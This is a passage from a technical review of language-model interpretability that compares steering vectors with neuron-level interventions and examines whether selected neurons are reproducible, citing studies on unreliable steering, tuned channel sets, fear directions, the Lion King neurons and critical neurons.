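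v = mean of r on target inputs − mean of r on comparison inputs

During generation, they replace r with r + λv, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

A researcher can also remove a direction. If v̂ is v scaled to length 1, removal replaces r with

r − (r · v̂)v̂

Subtraction changes every input's activation by the same amount, whereas removal takes away each activation's own component along v̂. Suppose two inputs have components of 4 and 1. Removal leaves zero in both, so the inputs can no longer be told apart along v̂. Subtracting 2.5v̂ leaves 1.5 and −1.5, which preserves the difference between them.

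Removing the component has the same drawback as zero ablation, because zero may be an unusual value for it. Setting the component to its average on ordinary text avoids this problem.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

Adding the same vector to every input works only if every input needs roughly the same change. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how often this is true in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. One set tests short-sightedness with choices such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

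For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions and appended the matching answer to one copy of each and the opposite answer to another. He recorded the residual stream after layer 13 at the answer token and averaged the 250 differences between the two copies. He then added this average vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in the matching answer's logit minus the opposite answer's logit.

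The average effect was positive, but the vector made the matching answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This failure rate ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours that responded best, the vector raised the logit difference by 2 to 3 on average and failed on 10% to 23% of questions, depending on how the training prompts were written. For the six that responded worst, it failed on about half.

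Two geometric measures of the training data predicted which behaviours would respond to steering. One is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, which is 1 if all the differences point the same way. The other is how well the matching and opposite answers separate along the steering vector, measured by Cohen's d. Higher values of both went with larger effects and fewer failures. Researchers can compute both measures without running any steering experiments, and can treat low values as a sign that steering may fail.

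The cosine with the steering vector can make the questions' differences seem more alike than they are. If the differences all have the same length and every pair has a cosine of c, each has a cosine of about √c with their average, which is the steering vector. A cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector therefore corresponds to a cosine of only 0.25 between two questions' differences.

Agreement also stopped predicting how well vectors steered when Braun changed the format of the training prompts. He tried seven formats, some of which opened with an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. With instructions and no appended answer, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs usually gave almost the same vector as 500. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. The agreement was probably high because the instruction adds a similar difference to every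 pair. So high agreement can identify a steerable behaviour when the prompt format is fixed, but choosing prompts that increase agreement doesn't make a behaviour more steerable.

The seven formats produced quite different vectors, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but largely succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Their successes matched much less closely on individual questions. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours, which fits the results. The answer token may also have contributed. If the matching answer in some set was usually "Yes", the differences would agree and the vector would work well only because it favoured "Yes".

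Braun also looked for directions that separate the two kinds of answer better than the difference of means. Using two standard classifiers, he found directions along which the two kinds hardly overlapped, even for the least steerable behaviours. But he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit the classifiers, which weakens the evidence. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels. Measuring the separation on new questions would show whether the directions reflect a real difference between the two kinds of answer.

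All these results come from one fairly old model and a single answer token, so the failure rates may not carry over to newer models or longer answers.

### Small sets with tuned strengths

Changing a few units by carefully chosen amounts is a middle option between intervening on one neuron and intervening on a whole direction. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* to make models perform a task without being told what it is. They changed attention output channels rather than MLP neurons, and only at the last token of the prompt.

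For each task, they compared prompts containing ten worked examples with prompts containing none. The difference in a channel's average activation between the two sets of prompts gives a natural size for changing that channel. They used this difference and a modified gradient similar to AttnLRP to estimate each channel's effect on the correct answer, and started with the n channels that had the highest estimates. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusted the strengths of the changes and swapped channels in and out, keeping at most n, to make the correct answers more likely.

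The repeated adjustment matters because the effect of changing one channel depends on how much the others change. Suppose raising two channels by x and y changes a logit by x + y − 1.5xy. Raising either channel alone by 1 raises the logit by 1, but raising both by 1 raises it by only 0.5. Ernst and colleagues found such interactions in Llama 3.2 3B when it translated English words into French. Among the 16 channels with the highest estimates, some lowered the correct answer's logit when changed alone. For pairs of channels from different layers, the best result came from giving the two channels different strengths.

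The next table gives average accuracy on six tasks where the answer is not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, and six where the answer is in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from a list. A function vector is an earlier kind of steering vector, built by averaging the outputs of attention heads that matter for many tasks.

| Intervention | Channels changed | Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer not in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer in prompt |
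|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| Function vector, best layer | – | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% |
| Highest estimates, one shared strength | 64 | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| Highest estimates, one shared strength | 3,072 or 4,096 | 84% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Tuned set | 64 | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% |
| Tuned set | 3,072 or 4,096 | 90% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

With tuned strengths, 64 channels did almost as well as thousands, but they did much worse when all channels shared one strength. A researcher can therefore make up for crudely set strengths by using more units. With tuning, 4 to 32 channels were enough on many tasks, though sets this small worked much better when the channels came from several layers. Sets of 64 or more could work within a single layer.

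The comparison with function vectors is less informative. The optimiser fitted the tuned sets to each task's correct answers, whereas a function vector is just an average. Ernst and colleagues also didn't match the size of the two changes, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so we don't know what else either intervention did to the model. Because the sets were tuned to produce correct answers, they may not contain the channels the model normally uses for the task. Arora and colleagues provide useful complementary evidence. They found that about 200 neurons can account for a model's choice of verb form, and they kept those neurons at their normal values instead of searching for new values.

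Longer texts were harder to control with a small set. On AxBench, which scores steered answers for concept, fluency and instruction-following, tuned sets matched recent steering vectors when they contained as many channels as the residual stream has dimensions (2,304 or 3,584). They did about as well with 1,024 channels and worse with fewer, though 64 channels still matched some older methods. This comparison is fairer than the one with function vectors because each method's score accounts for damage to fluency.

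The chosen sets also overlapped heavily. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they had steered successfully in Gemma 2 9B, using 256 channels for each, and found that 81 channels appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Channels shared by so many concepts can't determine which one the model writes about. They probably help bring any concept into the text, and the remaining channels would then specify which one.

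### A coefficient for every neuron

In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rescale every MLP neuron in the model, each by its own factor. They aim to change a behaviour as much as possible for a given amount of disruption.

The method estimates two numbers for each neuron j. The benefit, gⱼ, is how quickly the log-probability of chosen words, such as the first words of a refusal, changes as the neuron's factor moves away from 1. It is the gradient times the activation, summed over tokens. The side effect, Fⱼ, is how sensitive the model's output on ordinary text is to the same factor. It is the average square of the corresponding gradient, computed on model-written continuations of Wikipedia text.

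If Δⱼ is the change in the neuron's factor, the estimated benefit of the whole intervention is the sum of gⱼΔⱼ, and the estimated disruption is half the sum of FⱼΔⱼ². Wu and colleagues maximise the benefit while keeping the disruption within a budget ε. At the best solution, a little more disruption must buy the same benefit at every neuron, because otherwise it would pay to move some of the budget from one neuron to another. The benefit per unit of disruption is gⱼ/(FⱼΔⱼ), so Δⱼ has to be proportional to gⱼ/Fⱼ. Using up the whole budget then fixes the scale:

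factor for neuron j = 1 + √(2ε / Σ(gₖ²/Fₖ)) × gⱼ/Fⱼ

In practice, they also add a constant to every Fⱼ so that neurons whose Fⱼ is close to zero don't get enormous factors. Three imaginary neurons illustrate the formula with a budget of 0.22.

| Neuron | Benefit, g | Cost, F | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 9 | 1.07 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 1.60 |
| R | −1 | 1 | 0.80 |

P and Q have the same benefit, but P hardly changes because the model depends on it for ordinary text. The total benefit is 2.2. If the two neurons with the highest gradients were raised by the same factor instead, the budget would limit that factor to 1.21 and the benefit to 1.26.

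Wu and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests, toxic text and false answers. They compared it with contrastive activation addition (the steering-vector method that Braun studied) and with raising or lowering a set of high-gradient neurons by one shared factor. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is how often the model showed the unwanted behaviour, and the second is its average score on three tests of general ability.

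| Behaviour and model | Unaltered | Steering vector | Shared factor | Factor per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Llama 3 8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 14.8 / 60.2 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 14.0 / 65.1 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxic text, Llama 2 7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 34.5 / 35.4 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 19.5 / 75.0 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
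| False answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 14.8 / 70.6 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 31.0 / 75.0 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

The last two columns are the most useful to compare because both methods use the same kind of gradient. Individual factors preserved more ability in every row, usually with similar or better control of the behaviour. They still caused a noticeable drop in ability, 3.6 points, for harmful requests in Llama 3.

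The steering vector did poorly throughout, but Wu and colleagues report each method at the strength that reduced the unwanted behaviour most, rather than matching the methods on strength or loss of ability. Their neuron method also optimises the probability of specific words, which the steering vector, a difference of means, doesn't do. We therefore can't conclude from this test that directions are worse than neurons.

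The general-ability scores also leave out some likely side effects. None of the three tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, a serious problem with Eswar and colleagues' refusal edits. The answers that Wu and colleagues promoted to reduce falsehoods included "I don't know", so part of the fall to 0.8% could come from the model declining to answer more often.

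Their formula assumes that neurons' effects on the behaviour add up and that their side effects on ordinary text don't interact. They checked the estimates by halving the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, and nearly all the predictions came within 20% of the measured changes in both the target words and the output on ordinary text. This seems to conflict with the interactions that Ernst and colleagues found, but halving an activation keeps it between zero and its usual value, while switching on a new task can require much larger changes at a single token.

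### A fear direction and fear neurons

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between a direction and a set of neurons. Zhou used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to judge photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model first writes a structured description of the damage, then rates the building as safe, restricted or unsafe. It strongly tended to avoid the "unsafe" rating, and Zhou asked whether a representation of fear could make it more cautious.

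Zhou found the direction and the neurons using photographs of emotional scenes, after screening out images of disasters and damaged buildings. The direction is the difference in mean activation between frightening and neutral scenes at layers 22 to 24. To choose a set of 256 neurons, Zhou combined four activation-based rankings, including Cohen's d and how often a neuron is among the most active in its layer. The rankings agreed very little.

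Zeroing these neurons lowered the share of frightening scenes that the model labelled correctly by 13 points and hardly changed its performance on other emotions. Zhou compared this with 20 draws from each of four kinds of control: random neurons, random neurons from the same layers, neurons of similar activation size, and neurons chosen by rerunning the whole selection with shuffled emotion labels. No kind of control produced an average drop close to 13 points, and the top of their 95% ranges was about 5 points.

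Zhou then applied both interventions to 65 new buildings, 37 of which were truly unsafe.

| Intervention | Unsafe buildings rated unsafe (of 37) | Other buildings rated unsafe (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Random direction of the same length | 12 | 2 |
| Fear neurons doubled | 11 | 1 |
| Fear neurons zeroed | 11 | 1 |
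| Random neurons from the same layers | 9 | 0 |

The direction had a large effect whether Zhou added or subtracted it, but a direction for happiness changed the rating of only one more unsafe building. So the effect depends on which direction Zhou used, not just on the size of the change. The result for a random direction comes from only one draw, but five more random directions at twice the strength also had small effects.

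By contrast, the neurons that mattered for recognising fear had almost no effect here. This shows that a set of neurons can pass well-controlled tests on one task and have no detectable effect on another. The two interventions also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the fear signal is too widely distributed for 256 neurons to carry.

One difference is that Zhou added the direction to every input but multiplied the neurons' activations. A neuron that responds to frightened people may be barely active on a photograph of a cracked wall, and doubling or zeroing a value near zero changes very little. Another is that only 51 of the 256 neurons were in the three layers where Zhou added the direction.

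The two interventions probably differed in strength too. Zhou added half the difference of means, which is about 7% of the length of the residual stream at each layer. If the three additions point the same way, they amount to between 16% and 19% of the stream's length by layer 24. That is less than the one-third that single neurons needed to switch language or arithmetic, although the models and behaviours differ too much for a close comparison. Zhou doesn't report how much doubling the neurons' activations changed the stream, so we don't know whether the two changes were similar in size.

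Zhou also did not compare the interventions at equal side effects. Adding the direction while the model wrote its description produced 17 of the 18 additional correct ratings, so the direction worked mainly by changing the description. Adding and subtracting it had opposite effects on the ratings, but both raised the average severity of the described damage, so the direction didn't change the ratings simply by making the damage sound worse.

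Zhou describes the main effect as a lower threshold for calling a building unsafe, not a better ability to recognise damage. This is convincing, since the model also flagged ten buildings that were not in the unsafe category. It is less clear whether the model became worse at recognising damage. Zhou's measure of discrimination fell from 1.52 to 1.03, but the unaltered model made no false alarms, and a single one would have reduced its score to 1.03 too.

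A researcher could lower the threshold without changing the model's activations, by accepting "unsafe" at a lower probability. Zhou did this until the model flagged 38 buildings, the same number as with the fear direction. Of these, 25 were truly unsafe, compared with 28 for the fear direction. The difference is too small to establish that steering is the better method.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

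Steering vectors performed worse than neuron-level methods in two of these studies and better in the third. This difference may depend more on how the researchers set the changes than on how many units they changed.

| Comparison | Larger effect | How the researchers set the unit changes | How they set the direction | Equal dose | Equal side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst and colleagues, tasks | Units | Optimised for correct answers | Average of attention outputs | No | No |
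| Wu and colleagues | Units | Gradients for chosen words, with a cost | Difference of means | No | No |
| Zhou | Direction | Activation rankings, then one factor | Difference of means | No | No |

In the first two studies, only the unit-level methods used information about the output the researchers wanted. In Zhou's study, neither intervention used information about building ratings, but the neuron intervention was a multiplication that may have had little effect on the neurons.

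A fairer test would derive both interventions from the same data. A researcher could take each MLP neuron's average difference in activation between frightening and neutral scenes and add it to that neuron's activation on the building photographs, first for the ten highest-ranked neurons in a layer, then for 100, and so on up to all of them. Changing every neuron adds exactly the MLP's share of the fear direction for that layer. At each step, the researcher would rescale the change to move the residual stream by the same distance, then measure the building ratings and the damage to unrelated tasks. If ten neurons worked as well as the full set, there would be little reason to use the direction. If the effect kept growing up to thousands of neurons with no more damage, that would be much stronger evidence for a distributed signal than any of these three comparisons provides.

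## Whether the same units are found again, and whether others would do

Researchers usually select the units they report as controlling a behaviour once, from one set of prompts. The same selection method might pick different units from other prompts, and the reported units might stop controlling the behaviour when someone rewords the question. Researchers measure the two problems separately, and a set of units can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

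| Question | Usual measurement |
|---|---|
| Does the selector pick the same units from other data? | Overlap between the two lists |
| Do the units still work on reworded or new inputs? | Effect of the unchanged set on those inputs |
| Does a retrained or fine-tuned model have matching units? | Correlation between activations on the same text |
| Would different units have the same effect? | Interventions on many subsets |

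### Selecting again from other data

The most direct test is to split the prompts in half, run the selector on each half and compare the two lists. Overlap is usually measured with the Jaccard index, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 units share 72, the index is 72/128, or about 0.56. Two random selections of 1% of a model's units would have an index of about 0.005, so even a modest overlap can be far above chance.

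*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured this overlap for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that reproduce its behaviour on a task. The researchers repeatedly resampled their data with replacement and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap index was 0.561, about what two lists of 100 connections would score if they shared 72. Circuits were less stable in larger models, and instruction tuning made little difference. The overlap could easily be lower for single neurons, because a model has so many of them with nearly equal scores.

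A low index can have several causes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates the changes caused by drawing new prompts of the same kind from those caused by rewording the prompts. Its improved method for scoring connections substantially reduced the first kind of change, so some of the instability must come from noisy scores. More data of the same kind would not remove the changes caused by rewording, because prompts with different templates tended to activate different circuits. The paper concludes that language models may be inherently hard to steer, since people can express a task in countless ways.

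Low overlap alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose 200 neurons have almost equal effects and a selector keeps 100 of them. Two runs could produce very different lists that work about equally well. To find out whether a set still works on reworded prompts, a researcher has to intervene on that same set with those prompts.

### The Lion King demonstration

Much of the recent interest in whether a set of neurons is the only one that would work comes from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. As Yavuz describes it, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Goodfire traced which neurons contributed to the answer and found a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When it removed them, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

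The example appeared in a 2026 essay by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who argues that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers believe. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B suggests that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently each neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

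That dispute is about what neurons represent. Even if all 18 neurons clearly represented *The Lion King*, intervening on only four of them might have been enough to change the answer, or intervening on a different 18 might have had the same effect.

### Testing all 4,096 subsets

Yavuz looked for the same kind of effect in three smaller models, then measured how much of each group the effect required. He wrote 20 two-step chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris, where the full question asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. He kept a chain only if the model answered both steps and the full question correctly, and the correct answer's logit was at least 1 above that of the intermediate step.

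The models answered nearly every individual step correctly but combined the steps correctly in only about half of the chains. When they failed, they usually gave the intermediate answer, so the intervention pushes them towards an error they already tend to make.

For each chain, Yavuz compared the full question with the simpler question about the first step. He ranked neurons by gradient times activation difference and patched each of the top 300 individually. He kept the six with the largest measured effects, plus the next six by estimated effect to avoid excluding every neuron that is weak on its own. He then patched every subset of the 12. In the table, an effect of 1 means that patching reduced the margin between the two answers to zero, and an effect above 1 means that the answer flipped to the intermediate step.

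| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Fewest neurons that flip a chain, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains where two disjoint subsets each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect of all 12 on their own chain | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect of all 12 on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
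| Correlation of subset effects with those on rephrasings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A few neurons were usually enough. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect grew gradually as the subset got larger. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results and calls this finding exploratory. The same pattern would also appear if a higher margin simply took more neurons to overcome. Suppose each of four neurons lowers the margin by 2 when patched. If the margin is 3, any two neurons flip the answer,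 so the four can be split into two pairs that each flip it. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes three of the same four neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap.

Adding up the effects of individual neurons does not explain every case of disjoint subsets. If effects added up, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only if together they moved the margin by more than twice its size. Gemma's median total effect was 1.82 times the margin, yet seven of its ten chains had disjoint subsets, so at least two of those seven must have had a total effect of less than twice the margin. In those chains, unless some of the remaining neurons pushed the other way, the two subsets must have had a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This fits another of Yavuz's results, that subsets on average had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up their neurons'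 separate effects.

These counts cover only the 12 neurons selected for each chain. In nine of the more confident chains, every pair of flipping subsets shared a neuron, but neurons outside the 12 might have worked too. Excluding the first 12 and repeating the selection would test this. Yavuz also identified disjoint subsets by the margin alone. He generated answers for four of the four-neuron subsets that flipped the Lion King question in Qwen, and all four produced "Simba", but these subsets were not disjoint because they all contained the same two neurons.

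He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and he patched activations, whereas Goodfire removed them. Model size could matter too. Cammarata claims, in an essay quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, that larger models learn narrower neurons. If so, a group of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model might be harder to replace than one in a 1-billion-parameter model.

### Using the same neurons on other questions

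Yavuz also kept each chain's 12 neurons fixed and patched every subset of them on reworded versions of the question. The subsets with the largest effects on the original question also had the largest effects on the reworded versions, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

Part of that correlation is automatic, because larger subsets tend to have larger effects whatever the wording. Suppose four neurons have additive effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one wording and 4, 3, 2 and 1 on another. The order of the neurons is reversed, but the correlation over all 16 subsets is still 0.67. A correlation of 0.98 is well above that, but comparing only subsets of the same size would be a stricter test.

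This result is compatible with the finding that different templates activate different circuits. *Demystifying Variance* compared circuits found separately for each template, whereas Yavuz used the same neurons and changed the wording. A set of neurons can keep working when the wording changes, even if a new search would find other units first.

The neurons had little effect on other chains, even though Yavuz patched in activations from the correct simpler question for each new chain. On the seven chains that all three models could answer, the median effect was between 0.01 and 0.03 of the margin. The 12 neurons seem to depend on the subject matter of their own chain, because neurons in a general mechanism for two-step questions should have affected the other chains too.

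By contrast, the nearly constant neurons in his capital-city experiment worked almost as well on new cities. So broad transfer is not always a good sign. Neurons that supposedly represent France should have little effect on the answer to a question about *The Lion King*, while neurons that supposedly control refusal should affect responses to many kinds of harmful request.

### Redundancy and compensation

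Disjoint sets can both work because units can be redundant, with several doing the same job at the same time. Suppose two neurons both detect *The Lion King* and a later layer responds to whichever is more active. If their activations are equal, zeroing either one alone changes nothing, but zeroing both removes the signal. A selector that zeroes one neuron at a time would therefore give each a score of zero.

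Compensation has a similar visible effect but a different mechanism, in which a later part of the model changes what it does in response to the ablation. Suppose neuron S raises the margin by 3, and a later neuron T normally writes nothing but raises the margin by 2 whenever S is silent. Zeroing S then lowers the margin by only 1, which understates its normal contribution of 3. Selectors also miss T, because its activation is normally zero.

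Yavuz cites two earlier studies that found compensation in real models. One found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small that took over when researchers ablated the main ones. The other described the "Hydra effect", in which later layers make up for ablated ones.

A researcher can distinguish the two by holding the remaining units at their original activations during the ablation. If T stays at zero, zeroing S lowers the margin by the full 3. With the redundant pair, holding the second neuron fixed makes no difference, because it was already active. The result is harder to interpret in a real model, because holding later units fixed also blocks the effects that S normally has through them.

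### Whether an explanation can be unique

Language models are too large to check every possible set of units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Researchers first enumerated a network's subnetworks and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that could describe what each neuron in a subnetwork computed. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and a single subnetwork could have several valid descriptions.

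They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement its intermediate steps. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that A or B is true and that they are not both true, while another checks whether A is true without B or B is true without A. To test for a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Two algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

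These are tiny networks on artificial tasks. They show that the standard tests can't guarantee a unique explanation, but not how many explanations a language model has. Yavuz cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. All the circuits were small and reproduced the behaviour well, and in one of them no single connection was indispensable.

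Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts a network's behaviour or helps someone control it. This seems right for steering. A researcher who wants the answer "Simba" can use any set of neurons that produces it without side effects. But uniqueness matters to someone who removes neurons to make a behaviour impossible, because the model may still produce the behaviour through other neurons. It also matters to anyone who claims that the model normally uses the selected neurons.

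### Matching neurons in retrained models

If a researcher trains the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, neuron 500 in one model has no special relationship to neuron 500 in the other. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Researchers therefore run both models on the same text and look for pairs of neurons whose activations are highly correlated. Each neuron has thousands of candidate matches, so the best one will correlate fairly well by chance, and researchers also need a baseline.

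In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They classed between 1% and 5% of neurons as universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. The baseline replaced the other model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons, so the universal neurons matched each other much better than they matched arbitrary directions.

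The remaining neurons may still represent information that the other models also have but spread over several neurons or divide up differently. Similar activations also don't guarantee similar effects, because two neurons can respond to the same inputs and write different vectors. The models are small by current standards, so the percentage may differ in newer ones.

Finding the same neurons after fine-tuning is a much easier test than finding them after a separate training run, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights and keeps its neuron numbering. Nearly all of Yona and colleagues' entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B were found again after fine-tuning. That suggests fine-tuning left those neurons largely unchanged, but not that another training run would have produced them.

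### Critical neurons found on any text

The most reproducible units reported are ones that the whole model depends on. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest sets of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. They added random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and ranked neurons by their average change in activation over 100 noisy runs. They then zeroed neurons from the top of the ranking until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

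In 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 neurons. Zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000. In the three largest models, the same intervention lowered the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. The researchers report finding exactly the same neurons in each model whatever the topic or language of the text, provided it was longer than ten tokens.

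The method may explain some of this consistency. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 in every coordinate, and embedding coordinates are usually much smaller, so the noise probably masked most of the differences between texts. For Llama-3.3-70B, the number of critical neurons fluctuated with weaker noise and settled at seven only when the noise reached this level.

These units are probably not neurons in the sense used so far, because Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion of them in the largest model, which has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons. Most of the critical units belong to the down-projection and may be coordinates of its output. Silencing ordinary MLP neurons did less damage. In three small models, zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs of the matrices that feed into those neurons raised perplexity to between 43 and 498.

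The researchers also zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons in two of the models, and measured perplexity each time.

| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

This is an extreme case of redundancy, because the model keeps working reasonably well as long as any one of the four remains. Testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Redundancy may also explain why zeroing up to 1,000 neurons with the largest gradients did only limited damage in the 70B models, since a gradient measures the effect of changing one unit while the others stay active.

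The table shows that none of the four neurons can be left out. Qin and colleagues take it as confirmation that they found the minimal set, but a different set might cause the same collapse. They could check by protecting these four neurons and searching again.

They also report that critical neurons stay in the same places after fine-tuning, but their results suggest that the size of the set can change. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct collapsed after they zeroed seven neurons, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from it, collapsed after three.

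The researchers found the same neurons on every text because the model depends on them for every text, so they are useless for controlling a particular behaviour. A selector that keeps returning the same units may just be finding neurons like these. Saha and colleagues recommend excluding outlier coordinates from an intervention or holding them fixed, because a small edit to them can damage the whole model.

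### Whether directions are more stable than neurons

Some researchers prefer directions to neurons because they expect directions to be more stable. Saha and colleagues write that learned features are empirically more stable than a model's raw channels, citing earlier work on sparse autoencoders. Averaging over many units reduces noise, as the pooling formula in the previous section showed. But people usually measure the stability of directions and neurons in different ways, and the choice of measure can determine which appears more stable.

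Suppose a researcher splits some prompts in half and measures how much six neurons differ between target and comparison inputs.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the first half | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difference in the second half | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The same 12 numbers make the direction look almost perfectly stable and the selection of neurons look worthless. The cosine between the two rows is 0.999, but the two halves share none of their top three neurons, so the Jaccard index is 0. If the neurons' write vectors have similar effects, intervening on either set of three would do much the same thing.

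The comparison can also favour single neurons. Suppose one neuron differs by 3 in both halves, while each of 100 others differs by +1 or −1 at random in each half. The same neuron always ranks first, but the expected cosine between the directions from the two halves is 9/109, or about 0.08. So directions tend to look more stable when many units contribute about equally, and single neurons when one stands out.

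Evidence from actual directions is mixed as well. Braun's steering vectors could be very stable within one prompt format but differed greatly between formats. For SAE features, stability also depends on how the SAE is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only about 30% of the features appeared in more than one SAE. The layer's neurons were the same for every seed, so neurons are by construction more stable under this source of variation.

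A fairer test would compare how much control each intervention keeps on new data. A researcher could derive a direction and a set of top neurons from the first half of the prompts and apply both to the second half. The researcher would then divide each effect by the effect of the same kind of intervention derived from the second half. If the neurons chosen using the first half shift the output by 1.9 and those chosen using the second half shift it by 2.0, the ratio is 0.95, even if the two lists have no neuron in common. The ratio puts directions and neurons on the same scale, provided that every intervention moves the residual stream by the same distance and the researcher also measures side effects.

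Comparisons between retrained models need a similar correction. A researcher can always calculate a difference of means from labelled prompts, so every retrained model will have a "refusal direction" of some kind, but it may not have a matching neuron. To compare the two fairly, the researcher could use the same labelled prompts to choose the best direction and the best neuron in each model, then test how well each controls refusal on new prompts.
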